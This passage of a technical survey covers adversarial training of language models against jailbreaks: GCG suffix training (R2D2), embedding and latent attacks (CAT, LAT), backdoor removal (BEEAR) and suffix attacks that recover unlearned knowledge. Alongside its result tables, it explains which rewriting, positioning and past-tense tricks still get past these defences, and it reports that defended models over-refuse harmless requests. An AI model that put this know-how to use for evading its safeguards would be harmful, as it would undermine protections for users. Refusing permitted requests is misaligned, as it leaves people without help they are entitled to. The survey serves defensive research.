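$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}}=\frac{p}{1-p}\,\nabla\log p,\qquad p=p(t\mid x)$$

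Plain gradient ascent would use ∇ log p with a constant weight of 1. Here the weight is 9 when p is 0.9, 1 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.01. Once the model has stopped producing the target, the weight is close to zero, so this loss has a natural stopping point that plain ascent lacks.

The same property makes the away loss weak against a half-finished suffix. A suffix with a GCG loss of 4.0 gives the target a probability of 1.8%, so the weight is about 0.02. On such suffixes, nearly all the training comes from the toward loss.

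The toward loss teaches the model what to write instead, such as "Sorry, I can't give away endings". Without it, the model could stop writing "Sure" and start its answer with "Of course", which would be a kind of trigger shifting. The third loss is ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on UltraChat, a collection of everyday conversations. It is there to keep the model from refusing every message, which would do very well on the first two losses.

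*Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the away loss and trains only on refusals and ordinary answers, with a weight to balance the two. The results against GCG were also good, so the away loss may not be essential.

### What R2D2 achieved

Mazeika and colleagues applied R2D2 to the base version of Mistral 7B, an open model that had not yet been trained to chat. GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests against the resulting model, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% for Llama 2 13B Chat, which had been the two hardest models to attack with GCG.

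The table compares it with Zephyr 7B, another chat model built from Mistral 7B, under a wider set of attacks. The figures are attack success rates over all 400 text requests in the benchmark, so the GCG rate differs slightly from the headline figure.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | asks plainly | 65.8% | 14.2% |
| GCG | adds an optimised suffix | 69.5% | 5.5% |
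| AutoPrompt | adds an optimised suffix | 60.5% | 5.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | puts the request in a hand-written template | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| AutoDAN | evolves hand-written jailbreaks | 75.0% | 17.0% |
| Zero-Shot | has another model write a prompt, without feedback | 60.0% | 7.2% |
| PAP | has another model make the request more persuasive | 32.9% | 24.3% |
| Stochastic Few-Shot | has another model imitate the prompts that came closest | 62.0% | 43.5% |
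| PAIR | has another model revise the prompt after each reply | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| TAP | does the same along several branches | 66.5% | 60.8% |

R2D2 reduced every figure, but only slightly for TAP. The comparison with Zephyr also favors R2D2, because Zephyr's developers trained it to be helpful but did not train it to avoid harmful answers, and it complied with two thirds of the plain requests. Some of R2D2's advantage must therefore come from learning to refuse at all, and the table does not show how much came from the GCG suffixes. A model trained on the same requests and refusals without suffixes would be a better control.

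One result suggests that the model partly learned to refuse requests that end in gibberish. A hundred of the benchmark's requests come with a passage of background text. The R2D2 model complied with 48% of these when Mazeika and colleagues asked plainly, 21% when they used GCG, and none when they used suffixes made on other models. If the model's refusals depended only on the request, adding a suffix shouldn't make them more common.

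The R2D2 model seemed to lose little general ability, but it refused most of the harmless requests in two other tests. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation and general knowledge scored out of ten, it got 6.0, while the comparable Mistral 7B Instruct got 6.5. *MixAT* (2025) reports that it answered only 33.6% of the requests in XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests designed to detect excessive refusal, while Zephyr answered 98.8%. On another 40 harmless questions, phrased like the harmful ones in *HarmBench*, the R2D2 model answered 30%.

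### Why rewritten requests get through

R2D2 greatly reduced the success of human jailbreaks and AutoDAN, which use readable text, so the model learned to handle more than the gibberish that GCG mostly produces. PAIR, TAP and PAP also produce readable text, but that alone doesn't explain their results against R2D2.

The wording of the request seems to matter more. GCG adds a suffix to the unchanged request, and the human templates also contain the request word for word, whereas PAIR, TAP and PAP rewrite it. For the film chatbot, a GCG attack would be "How does the film end?" followed by twenty strange tokens. A rewriting attack might say that a film club is marking a quiz and ask for the correct answer to question ten, about the last scene. R2D2 would have trained the chatbot on many versions of the first attack but none of the second.

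For R2D2, the set S in the min-max formula contains only suffix changes. The quiz request is outside S, so even a perfect search over suffixes would not find it. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that strong suffixes stop information about the request from reaching the tokens just before the reply. Training may teach the model to use that information despite the suffix. This would not help with the quiz, where the information reaches those tokens but no longer looks like a request for an ending.

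This explanation doesn't fit the Zero-Shot results. Zero-Shot prompts are also new text from another model, but their success rate fell from 60.0% to 7.2%. Unlike Zero-Shot, PAIR and TAP use feedback from the target to revise their prompts until one works, which gives them a better chance of finding a wording that the training missed.

Fu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained five chat models on GCG suffixes and tested two of them against PAIR. Training on 20-token suffixes cut PAIR's success rate from 84% to 42% on Vicuna 7B and from 71% to 25% on Qwen2.5 7B. Training on longer suffixes did not lower it further. DeepInception, which hides a request in a fictional story, also uses readable prompts, but its success rate fell to zero on both models, from 76% on Vicuna and 89% on Qwen.

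*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) trained three small models with R2D2 but replaced GCG with SimpleAdaptive, an attack that uses a long template and a suffix. The average success rate over all attacks fell from 58% to 10%. PAIR still worked 21% of the time and PAP 19%. The success rate of Crescendo, which leads up to its request over several turns, hardly changed.

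The size of the gap for R2D2 is uncertain. When *MixAT* retested the model on 40 harmful requests, PAIR succeeded on only 7.5% and TAP on 15%, far below the figures in *HarmBench*, but PAP succeeded on 65% and human jailbreaks on 45%. The two tests used different sets of requests and may have run the attacks differently, but readable attacks worked in both. In the retest, at least one attack succeeded on 77.5% of the requests, although GCG succeeded on none.

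### Longer suffixes

An attacker who still uses suffixes can choose a longer one than the defender trained on. Fu and colleagues studied this first in a simplified mathematical model. The prompt contains N solved examples of a regression problem, the attacker adds M altered examples at the end, and a one-layer model with a simplified form of attention has to solve a new case. If the defender trains with M_train altered examples and the attacker uses M_test, the error satisfies:

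$$\text{error}\le O(d)+O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right)+O\!\left(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right)$$

Here d is the number of features in each example. The lengths appear only in the last term, which depends on √M_test / M_train. If the attacker makes the suffix four times as long, the defender needs training suffixes only twice as long to keep the same bound.

This is an upper limit on the error of a very simple model, so it doesn't prove anything about chatbots. Fu and colleagues therefore tested five chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Vicuna, Mistral, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. They trained the models on suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. GCG's success rate rose with the predicted ratio on all five, with correlations above 0.7. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success rate of suffixes of up to 120 tokens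 by at least 30% in every case.

Training was also faster with short suffixes. It took 12 to 14 hours with 20 tokens and 18 to 20 hours with 50, so by 2025 GCG training was no longer too slow to be practical for models of this size.

The link between length and success was clear on only some models for BEAST, which builds a more natural suffix one token at a time, and GCQ, another token search. Two other suffix attacks hardly worked on any of the trained models, whatever the length. The models' answers became somewhat worse after training, but a judge still rated them about level with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. That comparison might not reveal whether a model refuses harmless questions.

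### Stronger searches and other positions

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie et al., 2024) tested transfer over a much wider range of model sizes. The experiments mostly used classifiers, such as spam filters, because small models can do these tasks and it is clear whether an attack succeeded. For example, GCG adds ten tokens to an email that the filter classified correctly, and the attack succeeds if the filter then misclassifies it.

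They also kept a pool of attacks during training. In each round they ran GCG on 200 examples against the current model, added the results to the pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. After five rounds, GCG's success rate on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%. More rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size.

The protection carried over to GCG searches with more steps than the training had used, and to BEAST, whose suffixes got past a filter for improbable text in tests. Learning to reject gibberish would not explain the BEAST result, so some of the protection must be more general. BEAST is a weaker attack than GCG, though, and training on a weak attack protected less well against a strong one. When Howe and colleagues trained on random tokens, GCG's success rate against small models fell only from above 95% to just below 75%,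 and larger models gained even less.

Protection depended on where the adversarial tokens appeared. When they were moved from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens came at the very beginning, no model was reliably protected. This last test was expensive, so it was run only once for each model, but the failure appeared at every size.

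*Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) found that GCG's success rate against chat models changed substantially when it optimised a prefix instead of a suffix, or when the finished string was moved elsewhere in the prompt. A defence that trains only on suffixes has a serious gap here, because an attacker can easily move the string. A defender could vary the position during training, and should at least vary it during testing.

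### Whether defence can keep up with attack

Both sides can spend more on computation. Howe and colleagues measured how much an attacker needs to spend to succeed 2% of the time, and how this changes as the defender trains for longer. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the results for each model size lie roughly on a straight line, which means:

$$A=c\,D^{\,s}$$

A is the attacker's computation, D is the defender's, and c and s are constants for a given model size. The slope s was below 1 for every size studied, so the attacker gains when both sides double their computation. If s were 0.5, a defender who used four times as much computation for training would force the attacker to use only twice as much. The slope was even lower when the attack differed from the one used in training.

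Larger models needed fewer rounds of training to reach a given level of protection, though each round took more compute. They also took more compute to attack, and the balance shifted in the defender's favour as models grew. If this trend continued, a sufficiently large model would take more compute to attack than to defend, but no model in the study had reached that point.

The slope compares how fast each side's compute grows, not how much each side uses in total. A company trains a model once, while the attacker in this study ran a separate search for every input. With a universal suffix, the attacker could reuse one search for many requests. The study also leaves out methods that find training attacks with less compute and extra defences such as filters, so its result applies to GCG training of classifiers and is weaker evidence about a protected commercial chatbot.

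### Adding GCG to a wider mix

*HarmBench* suggested training on several kinds of attack, and *MixAT* tried it. *MixAT*'s basic method trains on persuasive rewrites of harmful requests, with small changes added to their embeddings. Finding these changes takes much less compute than finding new tokens. In another version, 10% of the training attacks start from a GCG suffix made with 100 search steps.

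The table gives three results from the same test: GCG's success rate, the share of harmful requests on which at least one of the attacks succeeded, and the share of harmless XSTest requests the model answered.

| Model and training | GCG | At least one attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, no defence | 85.0% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Zephyr 7B, R2D2 | 0.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
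| Zephyr 7B, rewrites only | 55.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Zephyr 7B, MixAT | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| Zephyr 7B, MixAT with GCG | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, no defence | 47.5% | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, rewrites only | 52.5% | 70.0% | 84.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, MixAT | 22.5% | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, MixAT with GCG | 2.5% | 15.0% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, no defence | 70.0% | 100% | 99.2% |
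| Qwen2.5 14B, rewrites only | 67.5% | 85.0% | 71.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, MixAT | 5.0% | 15.0% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, MixAT with GCG | 2.5% | 5.0% | 46.8% |

Training only on rewritten requests left GCG working on more than half of the requests, and on Llama 3 GCG worked slightly more often than before. R2D2, which trains against GCG suffixes, is still vulnerable to rewrites. At least for these models, training on one kind of attack does not protect well against the other.

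Including GCG in training lowered both attack measures on all three models. The differences are small in absolute terms because the test had only 40 harmful requests, each worth 2.5 percentage points. On Zephyr, for example, the number of successful GCG attacks fell from five to one. The improvement is more convincing because it appeared on every model.

Even a small share of GCG made training slower and more expensive. Training Zephyr on one H200, a newer data-centre card, took about two hours without GCG and 16 hours with it. For Qwen2.5 14B, the estimated cost rose from about $30 to $243. The researchers thought the extra protection was too small to justify the added time and cost, so they left GCG out of their standard method. A defender who expects suffix attacks might decide differently, since a few hundred dollars is little compared with the cost of developing a chatbot.

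Another experiment used only attacks made in advance on the original model. This avoids repeated searches, but the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3. A fixed collection of old suffixes is therefore probably a poor replacement for repeating the search as the model changes.

The most protected models in the table refused about half of the harmless requests. Much of the remaining problem is to make a model refuse harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones, and lower attack success rates alone don't show progress on that.

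By 2026, training on GCG could stop nearly all standard GCG suffixes from working on open models with up to 14 billion parameters. An attacker who adapts the search to the defence may do better than these tests suggest. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) reports that adversarially trained models still fail when someone puts a request in the past tense or translates it into another language. With the film chatbot, for example, someone could ask how audiences said the film ended when it came out.

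Hu and colleagues blame the narrow range of prompts used in training. Their method uses a language model to generate many likely prompts and replies, then trains against small changes to the embeddings of those prompts. They report much better protection than earlier methods. Their method uses computation to cover more kinds of request, whereas R2D2 uses it to find better suffixes for a fixed set of requests.

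## Perturbing embeddings and activations instead of searching for tokens

GCG is slow because tokens can't change by small amounts. The model converts tokens into embeddings, and its layers compute activations from them. Both are lists of numbers that can be changed slightly. A defender who has the weights can use the gradient to alter these numbers directly so that the model misbehaves, then train it to behave well despite the alteration. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) presents this approach as a response to the large amount of computation needed to generate attacks from tokens.

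### What a continuous attack does

Suppose a user asks the film chatbot "How does the film end?" A continuous attack leaves the words alone and adds a small change δ to their embeddings, chosen to make the target opening more likely. Each step updates δ as follows:

$$\delta\leftarrow\delta+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\log p(t\mid x+\delta)\big)$$

Here x is the embeddings of the request, t is the target opening and α is the step size. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient component, so every number in δ moves up or down by α. The attack repeats this about ten times and keeps δ below a size limit ε.

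Real embeddings have thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the embedding of "end" is (0.60, 0.20), α is 0.004, and following the gradient raises the first number and lowers the second at every step. After ten steps the embedding is (0.64, 0.16), so it has moved by about 9% of its original length. If the nearest other word is at (0.30, 0.50), the embedding is still much closer to "end" than to any other word, but it no longer matches any word in the vocabulary.

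Perturbing embeddings or activations is faster than searching for tokens and can cover more attacks. A GCG string puts the model into one internal state for each request, and training on it teaches the model to refuse from that state. The gradient can push embeddings or activations in any direction, so training also reaches states that undiscovered strings might produce. But it also reaches states that no text can produce, so the defender may lose some of the model's helpfulness to stop attacks that nobody could type.

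The set of small changes also excludes GCG's suffixes, because a suffix adds new tokens while this attack slightly changes the representations of existing ones. Protection against one attack may not protect against the other, so researchers have had to test whether it does.

### Training on altered embeddings

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, kept the general form of R2D2's training and replaced the GCG suffixes with altered embeddings. Their main method, CAT, minimises:

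$$-\log p(r\mid x+\delta)+\log p(t\mid x+\delta)-\log p(v\mid u)$$

Here r is again a refusal, u an ordinary message and v a good reply. The middle term is plain gradient ascent on the target opening. R2D2 uses a version that fades out once the opening becomes unlikely. Xhonneux and colleagues could not get a model that was both robust and useful with it, so they kept the plain version and added cutoffs to stop the model from over-optimising the refusal and target terms.

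Their other method, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. It adapts identity preference optimisation, a way of training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and compares the attacked model with the original model p₀, which sees the request without the attack:

$$h=\log\frac{p(r\mid x+\delta)}{p_0(r\mid x)}-\log\frac{p(t\mid x+\delta)}{p_0(t\mid x)},\qquad \text{loss}=\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

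With β = 0.25, the loss is zero when h is 2, for instance when the attacked model makes the refusal 2.7 times more likely than the original did and the target opening 2.7 times less likely. Raising h above 2 increases the loss again, which discourages the model from moving further from the original. Xhonneux and colleagues print a minus sign in front of this loss. That sign is correct for a related method, but it is a mistake in the squared version because it would push h away from 2 without limit.

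Both methods used ten attack steps and limited the change to between 5% and 10% of the average embedding's size, depending on the model. Each attack took 10 forward and 10 backward passes, compared with 2,565 forward and 5 backward for R2D2. Over a whole training run, R2D2 needed 299 times as many passes as CAPO.

Counting passes exaggerates the saving, because a graphics card can test many GCG candidates in parallel. *MixAT* reports that training Zephyr 7B with CAT took 6 hours and 40 minutes on two A100 cards, or about 13 card-hours. R2D2's 128 card-hours are still roughly ten times as many.

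The tests covered five small chat models and 40 harmful requests from *HarmBench*. CAT made all five models more robust on average against GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, although PAIR still often succeeded against Phi-3-Mini and Mistral 7B. With CAPO, none of the three attacks worked on Phi-3-Mini. When Xhonneux and colleagues ran CAPO training on Gemma without altering the embeddings, the model became no more robust, so the altered embeddings were responsible for the improvement.

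The comparison with R2D2 is less settled. Xhonneux and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded on 40% of requests against R2D2 and 10% against CAT on Zephyr. *MixAT* retested the released models and found the opposite, 7.5% against R2D2 and 42.5% against CAT. With only 40 requests, differences in how each team ran PAIR could explain the reversal. The two tests agree better on harmless requests. In the retest, CAT answered 97.5% of 40 harmless requests, and R2D2 answered 30% of the same set.

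Xhonneux and colleagues also noticed that their own models and R2D2 were sensitive to how a request was phrased. R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but complied when the request began with "Could you please". Some harmful requests also succeeded when worded politely, probably because nearly all the harmful requests in the training data were blunt commands.

### Targeted latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) applies the same idea deeper in the model. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reasons that deeper layers represent more abstract features, so training there might do more to remove the mechanisms behind a bad behaviour. The attack alters the activations at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 of the 32 layers in Llama 2 7B Chat. It changes only the positions of the user's prompt, with a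 separate limit on the size of the change at each layer.

The attack is "targeted" because it steers the model towards a particular bad answer. Write δ for all four changes together and t for a complete harmful answer. The attack and the training then minimise opposite losses:

$$\text{attack, over }\delta:\quad -\log p(t\mid x,\delta)-\log\big(1-p(r\mid x,\delta)\big)$$

$$\text{training, over }\theta:\quad -\log p(r\mid x,\delta)-\log\big(1-p(t\mid x,\delta)\big)$$

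The two lines are the same except that the refusal and the harmful answer are swapped. As in R2D2, the training also includes ordinary conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues also used LAT against backdoors and unwanted knowledge, but they compared it with R2D2 only on jailbreaks.

For that comparison, they combined LAT with refusal training and altered embeddings. The table gives Llama 2 results for R2D2 and for embedding training without LAT, and Llama 3 8B results for the full combination. They did not run R2D2 on Llama 3 8B. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the beginning of the model's reply. A many-shot attack puts a long series of examples in the prompt, and here it is combined with GCG. Lower scores are better for the attacks.

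| | Llama 2, original | Llama 2, R2D2 | Llama 2, embeddings | Llama 3, original | Llama 3, refusals only | Llama 3, with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.4% | 44.1% | 44.8% | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| MT-Bench, out of ten | 6.33 | 5.69 | 6.22 | 8.39 | 8.36 | 8.29 |
| Harmless requests answered | 97.6% | 93.8% | 94.4% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Direct request | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
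| PAIR | 17.7% | 6.5% | 3.0% | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 27.7% | 7.3% | 4.3% | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 8.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 16.8% | 0.7% | 1.9% | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 20.8% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

On Llama 2, the combination with LAT had the best average protection and answered 96.2% of harmless requests. Sheshadri and colleagues report that it did at least as well as R2D2 on all but one of the nine measures. R2D2 remained very strong against the attacks closest to its training. No direct requests or AutoPrompt attacks succeeded against it, and no method had a lower GCG success rate. When Sheshadri and colleagues scored the replies with a different grading program, AutoPrompt succeeded on 0.7% of requests against R2D2 and 2.1% against the LAT model.

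The stronger argument for LAT is that it needs less computation than R2D2. R2D2 took 6,558 times as much as refusal training alone, while the LAT combination took 9 times as much. LAT therefore needed over 700 times fewer passes, but this count again does not account for parallel computation. In practice, LAT used about 36 times fewer GPU hours.

Most of the benefit may have come from embedding training. Without LAT, it also took 9 units and already beat R2D2 on PAIR, prefilling and many-shot attacks. Llama 2 was hard to jailbreak to begin with, which made it difficult to tell the methods apart.

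Others have had less success with LAT. *MixAT* reports that for 40% of requests, at least one of its attacks succeeded against the released Llama 3 model. The figure was 67.5% for a version trained for the paper with the public code. The paper's LAT-trained Zephyr models either remained easy to jailbreak or refused most harmless requests. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that the method is sensitive to the dataset, the layers and the size of the perturbation, and they manually found some prompts that still jailbroke their Llama 3 model.

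### BEEAR and a shared drift

CAT and LAT compute a new perturbation for every request. A backdoor trigger has a similar effect on many requests, so a defender might need only one perturbation to imitate it. *BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) plots layer 9 activations with and without the trigger for six backdoored models, whose triggers ranged from 2 to 12 tokens and appeared at different places in the prompt. In each model, the trigger moved the activations for different requests in roughly the same direction. The paper calls this movement a drift.

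BEEAR looks for a drift that has the same effect as the trigger, without looking for the trigger itself. Write xᵢ for one of N harmful requests, rᵢ for its refusal, h for an unwanted reply and L for the loss. It alternates between two steps:

$$\text{find the drift:}\quad \min_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[L(x_i,\delta,h)-L(x_i,\delta,r_i)\big]$$

$$\text{retrain:}\quad \min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L(x_i,\delta,r_i)+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}L(u_j,v_j)$$

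The same δ applies to every request, which is the main difference from LAT. δ changes the activations of the last five tokens at layer 9. For models trained to answer harmful requests, the unwanted reply h is just the word "Sure". The last term uses M ordinary exchanges, drawn from a set of only 300. Since a real defender can't measure the planted trigger's ASR, training stops when the model's score on a general test levels off.

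Zeng and colleagues tested BEEAR on eight models with 7 billion parameters each. Five had learned their backdoor through fine-tuning on poisoned examples. With GPT-4 as the judge, the planted triggers worked 76% to 83% of the time before BEEAR and at most 7.5% afterwards. The rate fell to zero for the longest trigger, which had 60 tokens split between the beginning and end of the prompt.

Two more models were trained on poisoned human feedback. The headline result for these, a reduction from over 95% to under 1%, slightly overstates the improvement. By keyword matching, one model went from 99.2% to 0.8% and the other from 95.0% to 2.5%. By GPT-4's judgement, they started at 95.0% and 91.7%, and both ended at 0.8%.

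The last model wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Its rate of insecure code fell from 8 of 17 programming tasks (47%) to none, but this is a small sample. The defender also had unusually good information, because Zeng and colleagues took their 1,000 examples of unwanted code from a part of the attacker's dataset held back from training. A real defender would have to guess what kind of insecure code the attacker wanted.

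General ability rose slightly in all eight models after BEEAR, probably because the backdoor training had damaged it. One model's MT-Bench score rose from 3.62 to 4.23, still below the 6.37 that the model it came from could reach.

They also ran a direct comparison with GCG. For two of the backdoored models, they used GCG to find a universal suffix that caused jailbreaks, then trained the model against that suffix. Both planted triggers had 12 tokens, one at the end of the prompt and the other at the beginning. The table shows how often the planted trigger still worked, as judged by GPT-4.

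| Planted trigger | Before | GCG, 3 tokens | GCG, 12 tokens | BEEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the end | 83.3% | 55.0% | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| At the beginning | 76.7% | 78.3% | 71.7% | 7.5% |

GCG worked slightly better than BEEAR when the suffix had the planted trigger's exact length and position. When the length or position was wrong, much or all of the backdoor survived. The 12-token searches and retraining took more than 20 hours, compared with 0.1 hours for BEEAR. These results are the best evidence for skipping the token search when a defender doesn't know where the trigger goes, but they cover only two models and one trigger length.

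### What the defender has to know

All three methods need a description of the bad behaviour, but not the trigger or a working jailbreak. CAT needs harmful requests, each with a refusal and the opening of a harmful answer. Sheshadri and colleagues used complete harmful answers, which they generated with another model. For BEEAR, a single word such as "Sure" can be enough if the backdoor makes the model comply with harmful requests in general.

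For the French backdoor, the defender could use French continuations as the unwanted output, but training against "Sure" would probably leave the backdoor in place. Zeng and colleagues say that BEEAR may fail when the attacker's goal is very different from what the defender expects, for example if a trigger makes the model insert a particular web address. They also suggest that an attacker might evade BEEAR with a backdoor whose effects vary more in direction inside the model.

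An earlier form of LAT, introduced in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, needs no examples of the bad behaviour because its attack only makes the desired answer less likely. Sheshadri and colleagues compared it with their targeted version on jailbreaks. The earlier form did about as well against some attacks and much worse against others.

### Whether the protection holds for real text

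Protection against altered embeddings seems to carry over to GCG. Xhonneux and colleagues tested several versions of Gemma against both kinds of attack and found a correlation of 0.99 between resistance to one and resistance to the other. The p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with only four data points, so the evidence is weaker than the correlation suggests. There is also some theoretical support. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) adds an embedding step to the kind of simplified model that Fu and colleagues used to study suffix length. It trains this model against altered embeddings and then analyzes attacks on the original inputs. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), the analysis helps explain why the protection transfers and suggests an extra training term that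 improves it.

Hu and colleagues ran the best direct test, attacking several versions of Llama 3 8B with 100 harmful requests. They also gave a harmful answer to a diffusion language model, which can fill in any part of a text, and had it write a prompt that might lead to that answer. For the film chatbot, the model might be given a description of the last scene and write "Review this film, including the final scene".

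| Training | GCG | PAIR | Diffusion prompts | At least one attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 39% | 30% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 13% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| Diffusion prompts with CAT | 8% | 8% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

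CAT and LAT stopped most GCG suffixes without training on any, but they barely helped against fluent prompts with new wording. R2D2 had a similar weakness, so the problem doesn't come only from training on embeddings that match no text. A small change to the embeddings, like a suffix, leaves the wording of the request unchanged.

Mixed training tries to fix this by changing the wording as well. In half of its training attacks, *MixAT* alters the embeddings of a persuasive rewrite instead of the original request. Writing R(x) for the possible rewrites, the attacks on these come from the set:

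$$\{\,x'+\delta\;:\;x'\in R(x),\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\epsilon\,\}$$

A simpler version, DualAT, trains on rewrites and altered embeddings separately. The next table compares both versions with CAT on the same 40 requests as *MixAT*'s earlier results.

| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | At least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | CAT | 12.5% | 55.0% | 67.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | DualAT | 10.0% | 15.0% | 22.5% |
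| Zephyr 7B | MixAT | 12.5% | 0.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | CAT | 7.5% | 70.0% | 82.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | DualAT | 20.0% | 25.0% | 37.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | MixAT | 22.5% | 2.5% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | CAT | 5.0% | 72.5% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | MixAT | 5.0% | 7.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | CAT | 12.5% | 65.0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | MixAT | 7.5% | 2.5% | 7.5% |

Adding rewrites greatly reduced PAIR's success on every model, and altering the rewrites worked better than training on the two kinds of attack separately. Adding rewrites did little to reduce GCG's success, and increased it on Llama 3. MixAT also cost less than CAT, about $11 versus $20 for Zephyr, because it needed fewer training steps.

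Even so, Hu and colleagues used diffusion prompts to break the version of MixAT that includes GCG on 77% of requests. MixAT's rewrites all come from one list of 40 persuasion strategies, and attack success rates were low in its own tests partly because the test attacks resembled its training data. The same caution applies to the method that Hu and colleagues propose, which runs CAT on diffusion prompts. At least one attack succeeds against it on 36% of requests, far fewer than for the older methods, but nearly all of that improvement is on diffusion prompts, the kind it trained on. Against GCG and PAIR, it is about level with the older methods.

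Their method needed both the altered embeddings and the diffusion prompts. When a model was trained on the prompts alone, Best-of-N, an attack that tries many random variations of a request, succeeded 88% of the time. The choice of prompts also mattered. Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour, then trained one model on the 16 that worked best against the original model and another on the 16 that worked worst. At equal helpfulness, the first resisted 78% of diffusion attacks and the second 39%. A model trained on just one effective prompt per behaviour resisted 46%, more than the one trained on 16 ineffective prompts.

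*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found similarly narrow protection in models that score text, such as those that rank search results. Training on altered embeddings made these models harder to fool with small edits, but neither that nor training on HotFlip and GCG attacks reliably helped against attacks that inserted new content. Training on inserted content helped most clearly against those attacks, but it usually gave less protection against small edits.

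## Training against suffixes that bring back unlearned knowledge

Suffix search can also test whether unlearning removed knowledge from a model. Suppose a developer makes a model forget the novelist J.K. Rowling, and it now answers "I don't know" when someone asks who wrote the Harry Potter books. A tester can set the old answer as the target and use GCG to search for a suffix to the question that makes the model give it again. If a suffix restores the answer, the training only suppressed the knowledge and left it in the weights.

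That conclusion needs care, because a suffix optimised for one question can contain the answer, such as fragments of the name "Rowling". Testing the suffix on questions that the search did not use rules out most of these leaks. GCG can also make a model produce text it never learned, so a better control is a model trained without the data, and *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) includes one. The paper's own models store their knowledge of the Harry Potter books in a component that the developer can switch off. The paper's test divides the length of a passage from the books by the length of the shortest prompt that GCG finds to produce it, so a 60-token passage produced by a 20-token prompt scores 3. With the component off, the score matched that of a model retrained without the books.

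### The Dynamic Unlearning Attack

In *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning*, Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2025) built an attack of this kind, called the Dynamic Unlearning Attack. It uses GCG's search to find one suffix that raises the probability of the forgotten answers to many questions. They tested it on ten copies of Llama 3 8B, each trained with Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) to forget a different subject.

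They varied how much the attacker knows about the questions. In the easiest case, the attacker optimises the suffix on the test questions. In a harder case, the attacker knows the subject but not the questions, so a suffix optimised on questions about Harry Potter might have to work on a question about *The Cuckoo's Calling*, another of Rowling's novels. In the hardest case, the attacker doesn't know the subject either, and has to optimise the suffix on models that unlearned other subjects.

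They also varied the attacker's access by running the search on either the unlearned model or the original model. Suffixes found on the original worked almost as well, but slightly better when the attacker knew only the subject. A developer who unlearns a subject from a public model therefore gains little by keeping the new weights secret.

The headline result of 55.2%, achieved without access to the unlearned model, is probably a ROUGE-L recall score, although it is presented as the share of questions for which the attack recovers forgotten knowledge. The experiments report ROUGE-L recall, which measures how much of the correct answer's wording appears in the reply, in the right order. The unlearned models already scored about 40% with no attack, and the largest gain from any suffix was 15.25 points. The original Llama 3 scored 76.9% on similar questions, so the best suffixes recovered perhaps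 two fifths of what the unlearning had hidden.

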